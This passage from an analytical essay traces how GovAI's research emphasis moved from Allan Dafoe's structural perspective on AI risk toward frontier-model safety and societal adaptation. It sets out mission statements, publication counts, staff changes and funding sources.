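One reader of the 2020 essay objected that competition often makes products safer, since many buyers will pay more for a safe car. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help a company win. In the example, competition gives the banks a reason to care about the $4 million and neglect the $11 million.

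The structural diagnosis is less useful when nobody can change the incentives. For example, no court can make rival armies pay for the damage they risk. Dafoe quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who found that even the Pentagon's supporters of human control concede that such control is impossible when a response has to be instant. The diagnosis also doesn't help the applicants whom the banks have already wronged.

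Someone planning for adaptation assumes that every bank can already buy the AI. A government might open an office where rejected applicants could appeal. If the office halved the harm to applicants, total damage would fall from $15 million to $9.5 million for each bank. Automation would then save slightly more than it cost, not counting the cost of the office. But the banks would still have no reason to check their decisions, and nobody would have asked why developers sell systems that need so much checking.

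Bernardi and colleagues sort harmful uses into misuse and accidents, and define an accident broadly, as a use with a worrying chance of unintended harm. The banks' decision fits that definition, but calling it an accident draws attention to one bank's mistake when every bank is under the same pressure. Their own example of AI decision-makers depends on this pressure, but neither of their categories accounts for it.

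The two approaches also overlap. Avoidance, one of the three kinds of adaptation, includes making a harmful use more costly than the alternatives, so a law that made banks pay for all the damage would count. Bernardi and colleagues take as given only which capabilities developers create and who can get them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also examine the incentives behind those choices, as they did with Uber's test car. Dafoe sometimes considered downstream measures too. In the 2022 chapter, he mentions the aim of keeping nuclear command systems separate from AI-driven cyber operations so that an accident would do less damage.

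### What stayed the same

GovAI has described its purpose in similar words for most of its history. In the report for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that the "fundamental mission has not changed" despite the move from Oxford. The word "transition" is missing from the mission statements in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) and the next year's report, but it returned in the GovAI report for 2025:

| Year | Who should act | Stated aim |
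|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Humanity | Navigate the "transition to advanced AI systems" |
| 2021 | Humanity | "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI" |
| 2023 | Key institutions | "positively shape AI's lasting impact on the world" |
| 2024 | Institutions | "make better AI governance decisions" |
| 2025 | Decision-makers | "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI" |

The 2018 statement comes from Dafoe's agenda and describes the whole field, while the others describe GovAI. The main difference between the 2021 and 2025 statements is that the later one refers to decision-makers instead of humanity. This fits an organization that now spends much of its time advising officials and companies, although mission statements are short and their wording may not mean much.

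The idea of value erosion also remained in use after Dafoe left. Bernardi and colleagues cite the 2018 agenda for it, along with *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a 2023 paper by Guive Assadi that GovAI lists among its outputs. The link is thin, however, because the citation supports one sentence about AI decision-makers, and their main argument for adaptation rests on the falling cost of AI.

### How far the papers represent GovAI

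Any account of GovAI's framing has to rely on papers by different people who were not writing on its behalf. Dafoe wrote the 2020 and 2022 essays alone. Bernardi worked on the adaptation paper during a GovAI fellowship in early 2024, according to *Jamie Bernardi*, a profile by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and then continued with the subject at that institute. The first three authors are listed in random order, so Bernardi's first place does not indicate who led the work. The senior author was Anderljung, who became GovAI's director of policy and research in 2024, so the paper had senior support at GovAI.

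In its report for 2024, GovAI placed the paper under frontier AI regulation, as a study of what such regulation can't do once capabilities spread. GovAI did not present it as a successor to the structural perspective.

The publication lists point to a different and larger change. Garfinkel's report lists 24 publications by the GovAI team in 2021, including seven in political science and international relations and four in economics. The next list, covering January 2023 to March 2024, has more than 60 items. GovAI highlighted three of them, all about the most capable models: one on safety practices at AI companies, one on publishing such models and one on regulating them. Korinek wrote or co-wrote all half-dozen items on jobs, growth and market power.

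In 2025 GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people and set up two new groups, one on risk management at AI companies and one on modeling threats. Frontier safety therefore probably took up far more of the centre's effort in these years than adaptation did.

### Why the emphasis moved

The spread of cheaper models is the best-documented cause of the change, because Bernardi and colleagues give it as their main reason. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one on how AI capabilities spread, so he could have carried the argument directly from one to the other. Concern about this spread was older. Dafoe's 2022 chapter gives six reasons why military AI is likely to be harder to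 control than nuclear weapons, and one is that AI assets and innovation are spread much more widely around the world. He took the list from a 2021 study with the historian Waqar Zaidi.

Governments also began asking for advice. In its report for 2023, GovAI wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to AI's possible effects while concrete proposals were in short supply. Such demand favors practical plans over general perspectives, but GovAI had started to move in this direction before the demand rose. On August 1, 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anderljung proposed in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* to work out what governments and AI laboratories should do in the next few years to "prepare the world for advanced AI".

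Much of the new demand concerned frontier models, so it explains the growth of safety research better than the work on adaptation. Some governments also want help with adaptation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Societal Resilience Team that monitors how people deploy frontier AI and develops proposals for regulators, communities and AI companies.

Staff changes explain part of the pattern. GovAI hired Manning in 2023 because it expected labor automation to become more important, and Manning wrote or co-wrote most of its later work on displaced workers. Dafoe, the main author of the structural essays, left for DeepMind. Bernardi and Heim also left for other institutes, which may be one reason GovAI did not name resilience as a new area until its plans for 2026.

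There is little evidence that funders caused the change. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI almost $3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds at least $170,000, so Open Philanthropy had supplied about 80 percent of the total. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $3 million for GovAI's general support. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support November 2024* (2024) records another $400,000 over two years.

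Both grants belong to the program on potential risks from advanced AI, and neither description mentions adaptation. General support leaves GovAI free to choose its topics, but its reliance on one donor could still influence that choice.
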